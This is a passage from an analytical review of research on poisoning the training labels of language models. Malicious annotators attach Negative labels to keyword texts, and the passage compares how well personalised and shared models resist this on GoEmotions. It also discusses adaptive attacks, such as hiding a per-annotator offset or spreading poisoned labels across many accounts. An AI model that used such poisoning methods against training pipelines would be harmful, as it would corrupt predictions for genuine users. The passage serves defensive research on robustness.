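Ferdinan and Kocoń kept the whole Experimental group malicious throughout and varied the compromise probability, the chance that a malicious annotator poisons a given label. They set it to 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, to represent attackers who sometimes label honestly. At the highest setting, an average attacker poisoned half of their training labels, or about 78. If both groups supplied equally many labels, roughly 3,200 training labels were poisoned, a quarter of the total. By comparison, Wallace and colleagues needed only 50 for their film-title attack, which used a much rarer trigger.

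Ferdinan and Kocoń compared User-ID with the shared model. They left out HuBi-Medium because User-ID is simpler to implement, so this simulation doesn't show whether ID tokens or learned user vectors protect better.

### Results

Both models scored worse with more poisoning, but the shared model's score fell much further:

| Compromise probability | Share of all labels poisoned | R², shared model | R², User-ID | User-ID's lead, in points |
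|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24.87% | 28.22% | 3.35 |
| 0.375 | about 19% | 19.68% | 27.50% | 7.82 |
| 0.5 | about 25% | 13.56% | 26.73% | 13.17 |

User-ID was already 3.35 points ahead of the baseline when no labels were poisoned. It could therefore have stayed ahead at every level of poisoning, the result emphasised in the paper's abstract, without offering any protection.

The drop in each model's score is better evidence of protection. From the clean data to the highest compromise probability, the shared model lost 11.31 points, or 45% of its score, while User-ID lost 1.49 points, or 5%. User-ID's lead therefore grew by 9.82 points, which is about three quarters of its final lead.

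User-ID's losses are so small that chance may account for some of them. Ferdinan and Kocoń report that its score changed by about 0.35 to 0.93 points with each increase in the compromise probability. Three drops of at least 0.35 would total more than a point, but the score fell by only 0.72 points over the first three increases. It must therefore have risen at least once as the poisoning got worse, which suggests that differences of about half a point between settings are noise.

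The shared model lost about 1.73 points per step up to a compromise probability of 0.375, then 6.12 points in the last step. Ferdinan and Kocoń suggest that so many malicious annotations kept the model from converging properly, meaning that training did not settle on a good solution. In another study of poisoned training data, Plant found that BERT's performance dropped by more than 30% on average when over half of the data was poisoned. A steep fall is not unusual, then, though the two experiments used different tasks and measures.

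### How much a simple offset would explain

Every text in the first simulation contained a keyword, so even the additive model from the previous section, which gives each annotator one fixed offset per sentiment, could have resisted much of the attack. Some algebra gives an estimate of how much.

Let *f* be the shared model's prediction for a text after training on clean data, and let λ be the share of all labels that are poisoned. A shared model that learns the average of all the labels will then predict

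```
Negative:              (1 − λ) f + λ
each other sentiment:  (1 − λ) f
```

for everyone. This causes two kinds of error for genuine annotators. One is a shift, because predictions for Negative are too high on average and predictions for the other sentiments too low. The other is compression. Two texts whose predictions used to differ by 0.40 now differ by only 0.30 if λ is 0.25, so the model distinguishes less well between negative texts and the rest.

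Both errors grow with λ². If each sentiment makes up a quarter of the genuine labels, the shift lowers the average R² by exactly λ². The compression lowers it by λ² times the R² on clean data, which was 0.2487. An offset for each annotator removes the shift, since it can lower the Negative predictions for all genuine annotators by the same amount, but it can't remove the compression, which requires raising some texts' scores and lowering others.

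The following table compares the losses this predicts with the measured ones, in percentage points:

| Compromise probability | λ | Shared model, predicted | Shared model, measured | Additive model, predicted | User-ID, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.1875 | 4.4 | 5.19 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 11.31 | 1.6 | 1.49 |

User-ID lost almost exactly as much as an additive model would have. With noise of half a point, some of this agreement is luck, and it does not prove that User-ID worked like an additive model internally. But the result gives no reason to think that User-ID learned anything more complicated than who tends to label texts as negative. The first simulation shows that an ID token is enough to learn this, even with only about 156 training labels per person, but not that User-ID can recognise an annotator who is hostile to one topic and fair about everything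 else.

That limits the conclusion considerably, because real trigger attackers would also see many texts without a keyword. Only 9% of the annotations in GoEmotions are for texts containing one of the 15 keywords. If the same attackers had worked on the whole dataset, an offset would have removed only about 9% of the shared model's squared error, by the formula in the previous section. To do better, User-ID would have had to learn how each annotator reacts to particular words, with only about ten training labels per keyword (156 labels across 15 keywords).

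Because the errors grow with the square of λ, the calculation also predicts that the shared model should lose about 3.4 points in the last step, more than twice the average of the first three, even if training converges without problems. That accounts for a little under half of the acceleration in the model's steep fall. About 3.5 points of the total loss remain unexplained. The random draw may have put more of the productive annotators in the Experimental group. If that group supplied 60% of the labels instead of half, λ would be 0.3 and the predicted loss 11.2 points, close to the measured loss. Bad luck in a single training run is a less likely cause, since Ferdinan and Kocoń analysed the best of several runs.

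### Best of five

Ferdinan and Kocoń ran the experiment five times and analysed the best result of each model at each compromise probability. A developer who trains the model once should therefore expect lower scores than the published ones. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

If both models vary equally, this raises both scores by the same amount and doesn't affect the comparison. A model with more variable results gains more. But to produce the whole 9.82-point difference in losses, User-ID's standard deviation under attack would have to be more than 8 points larger than the shared model's, which is hard to believe when its best scores stayed within 1.5 points of each other. The objection is therefore a weak one against the main result, but a stronger one against User-ID's lead on clean data, which a difference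 of about 3 points between the standard deviations would be enough to create.

Ferdinan and Kocoń also report t-tests showing that the two models differed significantly at the 95% level across the compromise probabilities. They tested User-ID's lead at each setting but not whether it grew, although growth of almost 10 points is hardly in doubt.

### What a fall in R² means in practice

R² penalises every prediction that is too high or too low, even when the error would not change anyone's decision. Suppose genuine annotators label a text Positive 60% of the time, Neutral 30% and Negative 10%. If a quarter of all labels are poisoned, all of them Negative, a shared model that learns the average predicts 0.45 for Positive, 0.225 for Neutral and 0.325 for Negative. These errors lower its R², but Positive still has the highest score, so an application that uses only the most likely sentiment would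 give the same answer.

The answer changes to Negative when the leading sentiment is ahead of Negative by less than about 33 percentage points among genuine annotators. On a text that they label 50% Positive and 30% Negative, the poisoned model predicts 0.375 for Positive and 0.475 for Negative. Poisoning at this level therefore mainly changes the answers for mixed texts. A developer cannot tell from an 11-point fall in R² how many users would see a wrong label.

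The choice of keywords also affects the size of the fall. Demszky and colleagues found "fuck" and "fucking" among the words most strongly associated with anger, and "fucking", "shit" and "dumb" among those for annoyance. Both emotions count as Negative, so when a malicious annotator labels an angry comment containing one of these words as Negative, the poisoned label is probably the one a genuine annotator would have given.

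Poisoned labels do little damage when genuine annotators often choose the same label. If genuine annotators call a text Negative 60% of the time, poisoning a quarter of the labels raises the shared model's prediction from 0.60 to 0.70. If they call it Negative only 10% of the time, the prediction rises from 0.10 to 0.325. An attack that used only words like "guy" and "reddit" would probably have hurt the shared model more. The published scores are averages over all 15 keywords and all four sentiments, so they do not show how User-ID would have performed under that attack.

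### Where the harmful predictions went

Ferdinan and Kocoń's explanation is that User-ID learns about the annotators and so makes its harmful predictions mostly for the malicious ones. Their measurements support half of this, since predictions for genuine annotators stayed nearly as good as before. But they left the malicious annotators out of the test, so they did not check whether the model predicted hostile labels for that group.

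That check would have been easy, since the Experimental group's poisoned labels were available. If User-ID had predicted high Negative scores for attackers and normal scores for genuine annotators on the same texts, this would have been direct evidence that it linked the poisoned labels to the annotators who supplied them. Without that evidence, other explanations remain possible. For example, the ID tokens might have helped mostly by separating genuine annotators from one another, while the attackers' labels had less influence for some unrelated reason. The good match with the additive model makes Ferdinan and Kocoń's explanation more likely, because an additive model protects genuine annotators by giving attackers a different offset.

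The test also says nothing about people without a trained ID, because User-ID had seen labels from every genuine annotator it was scored on.

### Attackers who adapt

The simulated attackers behave the same way whichever model they attack, because they are assumed not to know or care how it works. That assumption may be realistic for a group of angry customers, but an attacker who knows that the model receives annotator IDs has better options.

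One is to hide the offset. Suppose half of the texts contain a keyword, and genuine annotators label 30% of all texts as Negative. An attacker could label 60% of the keyword texts as Negative and none of the others. This attacker's overall rate is also 30%, so an additive model would learn an offset of zero, and the poison would affect genuine annotators' predictions on keyword texts as much as in a shared model. User-ID could still capture the pattern if it learned how annotators react to keywords, but the first simulation gives no evidence that it does. Attackers could not have used this trick there, because it needs texts without a keyword and that simulation had none.

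An attacker could also spread the poisoned labels over many accounts. With only two or three labels per ID, the model can learn little about each ID and has to fit the labels using the words in the text. In the simulation, each of the 41 attackers instead gave the model more than a hundred labels under a single ID.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) is a theoretical study of attackers who choose their data to reach a goal. It deals with personalised federated learning, in which each participant gets their own model but the models influence one another. In a gradient attack, a malicious participant sends false corrections to the model's weights, which had seemed more powerful than supplying bad data. The paper proves that the two are equivalent for convex problems, such as linear regression, and derives working data poisoning attacks from gradient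 attacks. In that setting, then, personalisation is not a sufficient defence, even if participants may only submit data. The proof does not cover DistilBERT, whose training is not a convex problem, or attackers who can choose labels but not texts. The paper is relevant here because a model's resistance to a fixed attack is a poor guide to its resistance to an attacker who plans around it.

Ferdinan and Kocoń acknowledge several of these gaps. They write that the limits of the resistance still need thorough examination, and they call for tests with other tasks, other datasets and more sophisticated attacks. They also present personalised models as an addition to existing defences, not a replacement. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a later journal article by them, *Fortifying NLP Models Against Poisoning Attacks*, in its entry for *Information Fusion, Volume 114* (2025), so the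 workshop paper may no longer be the only direct test.

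## Second simulation: a growing share of malicious annotators

In their second simulation, Ferdinan and Kocoń mixed keyword texts with an equal number of texts without a keyword, because people who attack one topic still have to label texts about other topics. With this mix, a fixed offset per annotator can no longer cancel the attack. They also added HuBi-Medium to test ID tokens and learned user vectors against the same attackers.

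### Design

Ferdinan and Kocoń first dropped annotations without any of the four sentiments and texts with fewer than three annotators. This left 18,198 annotations of texts with a keyword, 128 fewer than in the first simulation. They then drew the same number of annotations from texts without a keyword, for a total of 36,396. Positive was the most common sentiment in the keyword texts and Ambiguous the least common, so they drew more Ambiguous and fewer Positive annotations from the other texts to even out the totals. As a side effect, the presence of a keyword helps predict sentiment in this dataset even without malicious annotators, because texts without a keyword are more often Ambiguous.

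Ferdinan and Kocoń raised the share of malicious annotators from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points. At 10%, 8 of the 82 annotators were malicious. They poisoned every keyword text they labelled and left their other labels unchanged. They were chosen at random from the Experimental group, and at 50% the whole group was malicious. At lower levels, the rest of the group labelled honestly but was still excluded from the test, so the same 41 annotators were tested throughout.

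Ferdinan and Kocoń split the training and test data in a more elaborate way than before, adapted from Miłkowski and colleagues to imitate a system already in use. They divided the texts into a "past" part (15%) for the labels people give when they join, a "present" part (55%) for labels collected while the system runs, and two "future" parts (15% each) for validation and testing. They divided the annotators into ten equal groups, or folds, and evaluated the models on each fold in turn.

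In this design, the annotators under test are probably newcomers, who contribute only their past labels to training. That fits the paper's remark that the personalised models assume "minimal user knowledge". An average annotator has about 444 labels in the dataset, so a tested one would contribute about 67, of which 33 are for keyword texts, or about two for each of the 15 keywords. If the tested annotators' present labels also went into training, each annotator would contribute about 311.

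A fold contains about eight annotators, roughly four of them genuine, and these four have only about 270 labels in the test part. By a standard approximation, an R² of 20% computed from 270 labels has a random error of about 4 percentage points for a single sentiment. Differences between annotators add to this error. Averaging over ten folds reduces it, but small differences between models remain hard to detect.

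### Results by level

| Malicious annotator level | Average R² over the four sentiments |
|---|---|
| 0% | No significant difference between the models |
| 10% and 20% | Shared model highest, but not significantly |
| 30% | Both personalised models slightly ahead, but not significantly |
| 40% | Both personalised models far ahead of the shared model, and about equal to each other |
| 50% | HuBi-Medium significantly ahead of both others; User-ID not significantly different from the shared model |

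Ferdinan and Kocoń conclude that the attack's effects become significant once more than 30% of annotators are malicious. This does not show that 30% is a safe level. The harm from averaging in poisoned labels grows with the square of their share, so it starts small and may stay below what this test can detect for several steps.

The calculation from the first simulation gives an idea of the sizes involved. If *m* is the malicious annotator level and all annotators label equally often, a share *m* of the labels on keyword texts is poisoned, and none of the labels on other texts. Assume again that each sentiment makes up a quarter of the genuine labels, and that this holds for both kinds of text. The expected losses in average R² are then

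```
shared model:     m² (1 + R²) / 2
additive model:   m² (1/2 + R²) / 2
```

where R² is the score on clean data, and the additive model is the one that knows only each annotator's fixed offset. With a round figure of 20% for the clean score, the losses in percentage points are:

| Malicious annotator level | Share of all labels poisoned | Shared model, predicted | Additive model, predicted | HuBi-Medium, measured |
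|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | about 1.1 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.4 | 1.4 | about 2.1 |
| 30% | 15% | 5.4 | 3.2 | about 3.2 |
| 40% | 20% | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 25% | 15.0 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

An additive model should therefore lead the shared model by only about 2 points at 30%, even if it works as intended. With four genuine annotators per fold, a lead that small could easily fail a significance test.

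### What "stable" means for HuBi-Medium

Ferdinan and Kocoń call HuBi-Medium's performance stable and its drops minimal. They report that it lost about 1.05 points with each step up to 30% malicious annotators, then 2.4 points from 30% to 40% and 3.12 from 40% to 50%. Each drop is modest and smaller than those of the other two models, but together they come to about 8.7 points. That is too large a loss to call stable, given that the shared model lost 11.3 points in the first simulation with about the same share of poisoned labels. HuBi-Medium was the least damaged of the three models, but genuine annotators still received clearly worse predictions because of other people's labels.

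With 30%, 40% or 50% malicious annotators, HuBi-Medium lost about as much as the additive model would have. A model that had fully learned which annotators were hostile to which words would have lost almost nothing. The match doesn't depend much on the assumed clean score, since the additive model's predicted loss at 50% is 8.1 points for a clean score of 15% and 9.4 points for one of 25%. It does depend on the other simplifications, so it can't prove that HuBi-Medium learned only offsets. But HuBi-Medium's main attraction on paper is that it can represent an annotator who is hostile to one topic and fair about the rest, and nothing in these figures indicates that it did so.

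This is less surprising given that each tested annotator provided about two labels per keyword. The model could learn little from so few labels beyond how negative each person generally is.

### The four sentiments

Attackers set Negative to 1, which genuine annotators do in only about a quarter of cases, and set the other sentiments to 0, as genuine annotators usually do. Most of the damage should therefore fall on Negative. When 50% of annotators are malicious, the shared model's predicted loss is about 40 points for Negative and 7 for each of the other sentiments. The paper's charts fit this pattern. The scale for Negative reaches down to −40%, which suggests that at least one model did far worse than always guessing the average, while the scale for Positive stops at zero.

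All three models did about equally well on Ambiguous, except that User-ID was ahead at 40%. Ferdinan and Kocoń attribute the similarity to the difficulty of the category, since recognising ambiguity may require knowledge of the Reddit thread or the reader's culture. Another explanation is the dataset's design. Ambiguous was the rarest sentiment on keyword texts, so an attacker who removed it from those texts seldom changed anything, and a personalised model had little damage to prevent.

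Neutral was almost unpredictable for every model. The scale of the paper's chart ends at 4%, so no model explained more than that at any level. The shared model's score for Neutral rose sharply when the first 10% of annotators turned malicious, then fell again at 20%. According to Ferdinan and Kocoń, the few poisoned zeros happened to match what most genuine annotators thought of the affected texts. The same happened with Positive, where the shared model's score began to fall only above 20%. These two improvements account for the shared model's apparent lead at 10% and 20%. A small attack can therefore raise an accuracy figure, and a developer who watches only for a fall may miss it.

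User-ID was worse on Positive than both other models. Ferdinan and Kocoń suggest that people largely agree about what is positive, so a prediction based on everyone's labels is often more accurate than one tailored to the individual. If so, the ID mostly lets the model fit accidents in a person's few training labels. This weakness is easy to overlook in the average, where User-ID's better results on Negative, Neutral and Ambiguous at 40% outweighed it.

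HuBi-Medium did not have this weakness. It matched the shared model on Positive with up to 30% malicious annotators and beat it above that. Ferdinan and Kocoń attribute this to the word biases, which can capture the common meaning of words like "thanks". However, the shared model did just as well up to 30% without word biases, so they can't be necessary for predicting Positive. They may still have protected HuBi-Medium from the weakness seen in User-ID.

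### Why User-ID held up once and failed once

At the highest setting of each simulation, half of the annotators were malicious and about a quarter of all labels were poisoned. User-ID lost only 1.5 points in one case and its significant lead over the shared model in the other. The two settings differ in several ways at once:

| | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that contain a keyword | 100% | 50% |
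| Chance that an attacker poisons a keyword text | 50% | 100% |
| Poisoned share of all labels | about 25% | about 25% |
| Poisoned share of labels on keyword texts | about 25% | about 50% |
| Training labels from a tested annotator | about 156 | about 67, if only past labels count |
| Those for keyword texts | about 156 | about 33 |
| Published score | best of five runs | average of ten folds |

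Ferdinan and Kocoń blame the small number of annotators per text, which they think made User-ID rely more on the words than on the ID. They add that GoEmotions lacks the denser labelling needed to check this.

The small number of annotators per text cannot fully explain this result, because texts had equally few in the first simulation, where User-ID did well. The higher concentration of poison must also play a part. In the second simulation with 50% malicious annotators, all three annotators of a keyword text are attackers about 12.5% of the time, and the model then gets no genuine label for that text. In the first simulation, the chance that all three labels were poisoned was only about 1.6%. Having few annotators per text may therefore be harmless until attackers supply all the labels for a larger share of texts.

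The keyword-specific attack is also harder to isolate, regardless of the number of annotators, because an offset now removes only half of the shift in the predictions. This explains why User-ID should do worse in the second simulation, but not why it matched HuBi-Medium at 40% and fell behind at 50%.

The shortage of labels from each tested annotator is another possible explanation. *Personalized Large Language Models* (Woźniak, Koptyra and colleagues, 2024), which Kocoń co-wrote, provides some indirect evidence for it. Larger language models trained on unpoisoned GoEmotions labels performed consistently better with the annotator's ID in the prompt than without it. Having at most five annotators per text evidently did not prevent those models from using the ID. But their training data contained more than 146,000 annotations from 72 people, or about 2,000 per person, thirty times as many as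 a tested annotator probably contributed in the second simulation.

Chance may also have played a part, since User-ID's failure is a single result at one level. A model can also miss significance because its scores vary a lot between folds, even if its average is well above the other model's.

Ferdinan and Kocoń did not run an ablation, an experiment that changes one of these factors and holds the rest fixed, so we cannot tell which explanation is correct. The review data of Miłkowski and colleagues would suit such an experiment because each of its 7,000 reviews has about 50 ratings. A researcher could run the poisoning simulation on 420 reviews with all their ratings, then on all 7,000 reviews with three ratings each. Both versions would have about 21,000 labels, so a difference in User-ID's resistance to poisoning would suggest that the number of annotators per text affects it.

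The dblp entry for Ferdinan and Kocoń's later journal article, *Fortifying NLP Models Against Poisoning Attacks*, gives no tasks, attacks or results, so it doesn't help to decide between the explanations. The article's subtitle, "The power of personalized prediction architectures", implies a favourable verdict.

### ID tokens or learned vectors

HuBi-Medium outperformed User-ID overall at one of the six levels. Ferdinan and Kocoń again credit the word biases, and also argue that training can adjust a user vector more precisely than it can a single ID token.

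The greater precision of the user vector may come from its position in the model. It acts on the scores through a few small layers at the end, whereas the numbers for an ID token pass through the whole language model, mixed with the words of the text. A training step can therefore change the effect of a user vector without disturbing much else. Size can't explain the difference, because a user vector in this experiment has only 82 numbers, while a token in DistilBERT has 768.

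HuBi-Medium also used dropout, a safeguard that does not depend on learned vectors. At each training step, dropout blanked out a random fifth of the user representation, which makes a model less likely to rely on accidents in a person's labels. Ferdinan and Kocoń did not remove the vectors, word biases and dropout one at a time, or add word biases to User-ID, so we cannot tell which of the three made the difference. Their result favours HuBi-Medium as a whole, and its extra training time was negligible on a dataset of this size.

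### How far to trust the comparisons

In the second simulation, neither personalised model had a significant lead with 0, 10, 20 or 30% malicious annotators, and the shared model had the highest average at two of those levels. Ferdinan and Kocoń write in the abstract that the personalised model outperforms the baseline "consistently at any malicious annotation level", which is true of User-ID in the first simulation but not of either personalised model in the second. They also write in the introduction that the differences in favour of the personalised models grow with the group of attackers, but for User-ID the difference was significant at 40% and no longer significant at 50%.

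The significance tests are less reliable than the stated 95% confidence implies. Ferdinan and Kocoń used a t-test for independent samples on the grounds that the models ran in isolation and could not affect each other. However, each model's ten scores are not independent of one another, because any two folds share most of their training data. A test that treats them as independent tends to overstate the certainty of a difference.

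However, the independent test also makes real differences harder to find. All the models were evaluated on the same ten folds, and a fold with unusual annotators is likely to lower every model's score. A paired test would remove this shared variation by comparing the models within each fold, but the independent test leaves it in. The lack of a significant difference up to 30% is therefore weak evidence that the models were equally good.

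Ferdinan and Kocoń describe one copy of the dataset for each malicious annotator level, so all ten folds appear to have the same attackers. If so, no statistical test across the folds can account for luck in the choice of attackers. This choice matters because GoEmotions annotators labelled very different amounts. Woźniak and colleagues excluded everyone with less than 5% as many annotations as the most productive person, and 72 of the 82 annotators remained after this and a further cleaning step. Eight malicious annotators could therefore supply far more or far less than 10% of the labels. Repeating the simulation with several random draws of attackers would show how much the results depend on who is chosen.

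The simulation also allowed 90 tests, across six levels, three pairs of models and five scores (four sentiments and an overall average). If the models were all equally good, four or five of these tests would be significant by chance. User-ID's isolated lead on Ambiguous at 40% may be one of them. HuBi-Medium's overall lead is harder to attribute to chance, because it was significant at both 40% and 50%, the two levels where the gap should in theory be largest.

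### The missing majority vote

The shared model learned from every individual label, so even a lone attacker had some influence on each keyword text they labelled. A majority vote would have removed many of these malicious labels before training, and such a baseline would have been possible because each keyword text had at least three annotators.

If the genuine annotators agree that a text is not negative, attackers need two of three votes to change its label. With a random assignment of annotators from a large pool, this happens with probability 3*m*² − 2*m*³. Genuine annotators often disagree, however, and an attacker then needs only one honest ally. The last two columns of the table are for texts that genuine annotators call Negative 20% of the time:

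| Malicious annotator level | Poisoned majority if genuine annotators agree | Mixed texts: average share of Negative labels | Mixed texts: chance of a Negative majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 28% | 19.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 36% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 44% | 41.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 52% | 53.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 64.8% |

On texts where annotators genuinely agree, voting works well against a small group of attackers. When 20% of annotators are malicious, voting cuts the share of poisoned labels from 20% to 10.4%, which reduces the squared error to about a quarter of its value without voting. At 40%, about three quarters of the squared error remains, and at 50% voting does not reduce it at all. On mixed texts, voting gives no protection at any level. When 10% of annotators are malicious, the average share of Negative labels rises by 8 points and the chance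 of a Negative majority by almost 9 points. With more attackers, voting amplifies the attack.

A majority-vote baseline would therefore have been strongest with 10 to 30% malicious annotators, where the personalised models had no significant lead even over the simpler baseline. It would probably not have beaten HuBi-Medium at 50%. Training on majorities would also have lowered its score, because it pushes predictions towards the extremes, while R² measures how well a model predicts individual annotators' labels. On the mixed texts, the majority-vote model would predict about 0.10 for Negative even with no attackers, when the right answer for genuine annotators is 0.20.

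## ID tokens and learned user vectors compared on unpoisoned data

A personalised model can confine bad labels only if it uses the identity it receives. The attack simulations give mixed evidence that it does so on clean labels. User-ID led the shared model by about 3 points in the first simulation, but no model led significantly in the second. Researchers who study honest disagreement have compared the same kinds of model on many more datasets, without attackers.

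### Learned tokens on seven datasets

In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) tested five methods on seven datasets. Their "user token" works like User-ID. The table gives macro F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every label category equally. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

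| Dataset and task | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Agreement | F1, text only | F1, user token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse, abuse of chatbots | 8 | 1,521 | 0.65 | 85.9 | 88.5 |
| Social Chemistry, who is at fault in a conflict | 2,500 | 47 | 0.58 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| ArMIS, misogyny in Arabic tweets | 3 | 943 | 0.52 | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| MD-Agreement, offensive tweets | 819 | 66 | 0.36 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
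| HS-Brexit, hate speech in tweets | 6 | 1,120 | 0.35 | 68.6 | 77.6 |
| GoEmotions, six basic emotions | 82 | 2,576 | 0.27 | 68.6 | 70.2 |
| Gab Hate Corpus, hate speech | 18 | 4,807 | 0.25 | 68.5 | 76.5 |

The ID token helped on every dataset, and it helped most on HS-Brexit. Three of that dataset's annotators were Muslim immigrants in the UK and the other three had a western background, so knowing who gave a label is especially informative.

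On GoEmotions, which both attack simulations used, the gain was only 1.6 points, although each annotator gave about 2,600 labels. Identity evidently does little to explain how honest annotators differ on these comments. An attack makes identity more informative because it adds a large difference between annotators that the text alone can't explain. The small gain on clean GoEmotions labels is therefore compatible with User-ID's strong result in the first simulation.

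On all seven datasets, the user token also beat a multi-task model that gives each annotator a separate output layer. Sarumi and colleagues had expected the multi-task model to do better because it has more weights for each person.

Sarumi and colleagues also propose a composite embedding, which starts from the average of the texts an annotator labelled positive and the average of those labelled negative. Combined with the ordinary token, it scored highest on the three datasets with agreement above 0.5, while the token alone scored highest on the other four. They conclude that the best method depends on agreement. But the combination led by only 0.1 points on ConvAbuse and 0.4 on ArMIS, too little to mean much. It led by 1.9 points on Social Chemistry, but annotators also gave the fewest labels there, so either scarce data or high agreement could explain the result.

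The ID token was less useful for predicting one label per text. When Sarumi and colleagues combined the individual predictions into a majority label, the ID-token model's lead over the text-only model shrank or disappeared on six of the seven datasets.

### Tokens against vectors

Ngo and colleagues compared User-ID and HuBi-Medium directly in 2022. Ferdinan and Kocoń were both among the authors. They also tested Past-Embedding, which represents a person by four texts that the person has already labelled, together with the labels. The macro F1 scores below are for models whose language model they trained along with the rest:

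| | StudEmo (25 annotators) | GoEmotions (82 annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 25.1 | 50.8 |
| User-ID | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| HuBi-Medium | 32.5 | 66.1 |
| Past-Embedding | 34.3 | 65.3 |

The three personalised models performed about equally well on StudEmo. On GoEmotions, HuBi-Medium beat User-ID by 10 points, which looks like strong evidence for learned vectors. Ngo and colleagues suggest that 82 new tokens were too many for the language model to learn properly.

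There are two reasons to doubt this. Ferdinan and Kocoń trained User-ID on GoEmotions with a learning rate of 0.001, about 33 times HuBi-Medium's. Steps that large can destroy much of what a language model learned in pretraining. The emotions in this comparison were also mostly rare, such as grief and relief. A model that never detects a rare emotion gets an F1 near 100 for "absent" and 0 for "present". The average is about 50, roughly what the shared model scored. HuBi-Medium's lead therefore partly reflects whether a model learned to detect rare emotions. When Ferdinan and Kocoń merged the emotions into four common categories, the difference on clean labels was no longer significant.

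Other comparisons from the same period contradict each other. Mireshghallah and colleagues predicted the ratings that people gave in their own film reviews on IMDB. A model without identifiers was right 45.1% of the time. Identifying each user by a random string of ordinary tokens raised this to 52.5%, compared with 48.9% when the same strings had separately learned vectors. Ten-token strings worked best, and at 200 tokens accuracy fell to 40.1% because the string left less room for the review. But these users wrote the texts themselves, so an identifier may have helped the model interpret a person's writing style, which it could not do for annotators who label other people's texts.

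Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for learned vectors in *You Are What You Annotate*. They assembled TID-8, a collection of eight datasets that includes GoEmotions and a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, who gave an average of 41 labels each. On the sentiment data, BERT was right 47.1% of the time from the text alone and 60.2% with a learned vector for each annotator. Putting the annotator's ID before the input as ordinary text reduced accuracy to 39.2%. Across five datasets and six language models, adding IDs this way made predictions worse in 28 of 30 cases.

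The smaller models in Deng's experiments failed to learn from IDs written as plain text, but a larger model in a later study did. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on five tasks, one of which used the same sentiment data. Including an ID such as "unique identifier 72" improved predictions on every task.

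Learned user vectors barely helped in a study of toxicity ratings. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, used neural collaborative filtering, the recommender technique behind HuBi-Medium, which learns a vector for each user and trains a neural network to combine it with the item. Each annotator had rated 20 texts from 0 to 4, and the vectors reduced the average error only from 0.81 to 0.80. The baseline already received each annotator's demographics, survey answers and past ratings, so the vectors had little to add. The best version also concatenated the user vector with the text embedding, whereas HuBi-Medium multiplies the two.

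In the same study, supplying past ratings as text worked much better. A model built on OpenAI's text embeddings had an error of 0.75 with the text alone, 0.66 with the rating history and 0.61 with everything known about the annotator. Twenty ratings evidently contained useful information about a person that training a vector did not extract.

Neither ID tokens nor learned user vectors are consistently better on unpoisoned data. The language model and training settings seem to matter at least as much as the choice between them. HuBi-Medium's lead at the highest level of the second simulation is therefore weak evidence for vectors in general.

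### Much of the gain may be an offset

To isolate a trigger attacker, a model must learn more about that person than a general tendency to give negative labels. Most comparisons on clean data do not test whether models do this, and two suggest that the general tendency accounts for much of the gain from personalisation.

Deng and colleagues also tried representing annotators by their labels. They learned a vector for each possible label and described each person by the average of the vectors for the labels that person had given. This average reflects how often someone uses each label, but not which texts they gave it to. On the sentiment data with BERT, label averages reached 62.9% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for individual vectors. With two versions of RoBERTa, another language model, individual vectors did slightly worse than the text alone, while label averages reached 60.3% and 58.2%.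 Individual vectors did better than label averages on GoEmotions, on a humour dataset and on CommitmentBank, a language-inference dataset, with at least five of the six language models on each. The label averages came close on GoEmotions, though. With BERT, they added about 5.5 points to the text-only accuracy, compared with 6.9 for individual vectors.

The other case is the model in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2024). It adds the annotator's vector *f* to the text's numbers *e*, and a final layer with weights *W* turns the sum into scores. If that layer is linear, then

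```
W (e + f) = W e + W f
```

The second term does not depend on the text, so each annotator has a fixed offset for each label. This is like the additive model in the earlier worked example, except that the offset applies to scores that the model then converts into probabilities. This was enough to beat a model trained on majority votes by 1 to 3 points of F1 on all three of the paper's datasets.

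A lead on clean data therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned how a particular person reacts to a particular topic. The losses in the attack simulations don't prove this either, because they also matched those of an additive model.

### How many labels a person must give

Sarumi and colleagues created about 3,000 smaller datasets by drawing subsets of the annotators and labels. With up to 18 annotators, the number of labels per annotator was the best predictor of how much personalisation helped (a correlation of 0.42, against 0.16 for the number of annotators). With more than 18 annotators, they found no significant correlations. In further experiments with a fixed number of annotators, the correlation with labels per annotator was 0.47. On most datasets, the gain levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per annotator.

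Far fewer labels per person can still help. The user token gained 5.2 points on Social Chemistry with 47 labels per person, and Deng's vectors gained 13 points on sentiment with 41. These gains make sense if the model mainly learns offsets. With 41 labels, the typical error in estimating how often someone answers "negative" is about 6 percentage points, by the earlier formula 0.4/√*n*, but 41 labels are too few to estimate the person's reaction to each of 15 keywords.

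The StudEmo paper supports the lower of the two estimates for the second attack simulation. In that paper, Ngo and colleagues used a nearly identical split and trained on the "past" labels of all annotators but the "present" labels of only 80%. If Ferdinan and Kocoń did the same, each tested annotator contributed only their past labels to training, about 67 in total.

When a model shares little between annotators, predictions suffer most for those with few labels. Mokhberian and colleagues showed this on MD-Agreement, where annotators gave 60 labels on average but a few gave many more. Separate output layers for each annotator raised F1 from 72.0 to 74.2 when every label counted equally, but lowered it from 66.8 to 61.9 when every annotator counted equally. Predictions improved for prolific annotators, while the layers for those with few labels remained badly trained. The added user vector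 improved both scores.

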